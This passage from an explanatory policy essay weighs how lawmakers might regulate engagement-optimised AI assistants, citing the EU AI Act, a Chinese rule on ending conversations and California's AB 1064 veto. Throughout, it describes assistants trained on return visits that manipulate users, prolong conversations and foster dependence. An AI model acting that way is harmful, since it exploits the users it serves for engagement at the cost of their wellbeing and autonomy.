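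Such proofs would therefore be most useful for supporting a specific claim, such as that the reward settings shown to a regulator are the ones that produced the released model. They would make it much harder to hand over a false file. Regulators would still need to ask staff why they made their decisions.

### Regulating effects instead of training

Lawmakers could avoid most of these difficulties by regulating what an assistant does to its users, whatever reward it was trained on. Two assistants that behave identically would then face the same rule, even if one was trained on return visits and the other on graders' scores. The rule would also cover clinginess that came from a system prompt or from imitating novels, since the effect on users is the same.

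Some effects are easy to check. To enforce China's rule on leaving conversations, an inspector could say goodbye in 300 different conversations. If no reply tried to prolong the conversation, the inspector could be 95% confident that the assistant does so less than about 1% of the time in such cases. The EU already has a more general rule about effects. Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, so a regulator who can prove the effect doesn't have to prove the intention. But the ban applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely, and an hour of unwanted conversation is unlikely to qualify.

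The main objection is that harmful effects are hard to define without banning useful products. California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of specified harmful conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the same day he signed SB 243, because he thought it might effectively ban children from using conversational bots (DLA Piper, 2025). The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that it targeted the most harmful characteristics, including "addictive engagement", and would still have allowed educational tools, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

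Newsom's objection is partly justified if the law tests what a chatbot is capable of, because almost any language model will produce a harmful answer to some prompt. A rule about how often a chatbot does so would be fairer, but someone would have to set the limit and, for dependence, also decide how much companionship from a machine is too much. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the new chatbot laws as an attempt "to determine the contours of a healthy synthetic relationship".

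Regulating an assistant's effects doesn't remove the need for company records either. To find out whether an assistant makes people more isolated over a year, a regulator would need to compare randomly assigned groups of users, and only the company can run that experiment. An inspector's tests could also miss behaviour aimed at 2% of users. If a rule bans particular tricks, a company can train the assistant to stop using them but keep the reward that favoured them, so the assistant learns others instead.

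A ban on engagement rewards would address the cause directly, and the people who write the reward code would know exactly what to avoid. But it would also apply to a tutoring app that gives return visits a tiny weight alongside exam results, and it wouldn't cover an assistant that became manipulative through training on thumbs-up clicks. A company could also get much of the same result without breaking the rule by choosing among finished models by return rate.

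Rules about effects therefore look like the better foundation, and a duty to keep records would support them. A law could require companies to preserve their reward settings, reward-model labels and launch decisions for several years, and to state under oath which measures of user behaviour they had used for each released model. The burden would be small, since companies need most of those records for their own work. Lawmakers wouldn't have to decide in advance that every use of return visits as a measure is harmful. If an assistant later turned out to harm its users, investigators could find out whether the company had trained it to keep them coming back.
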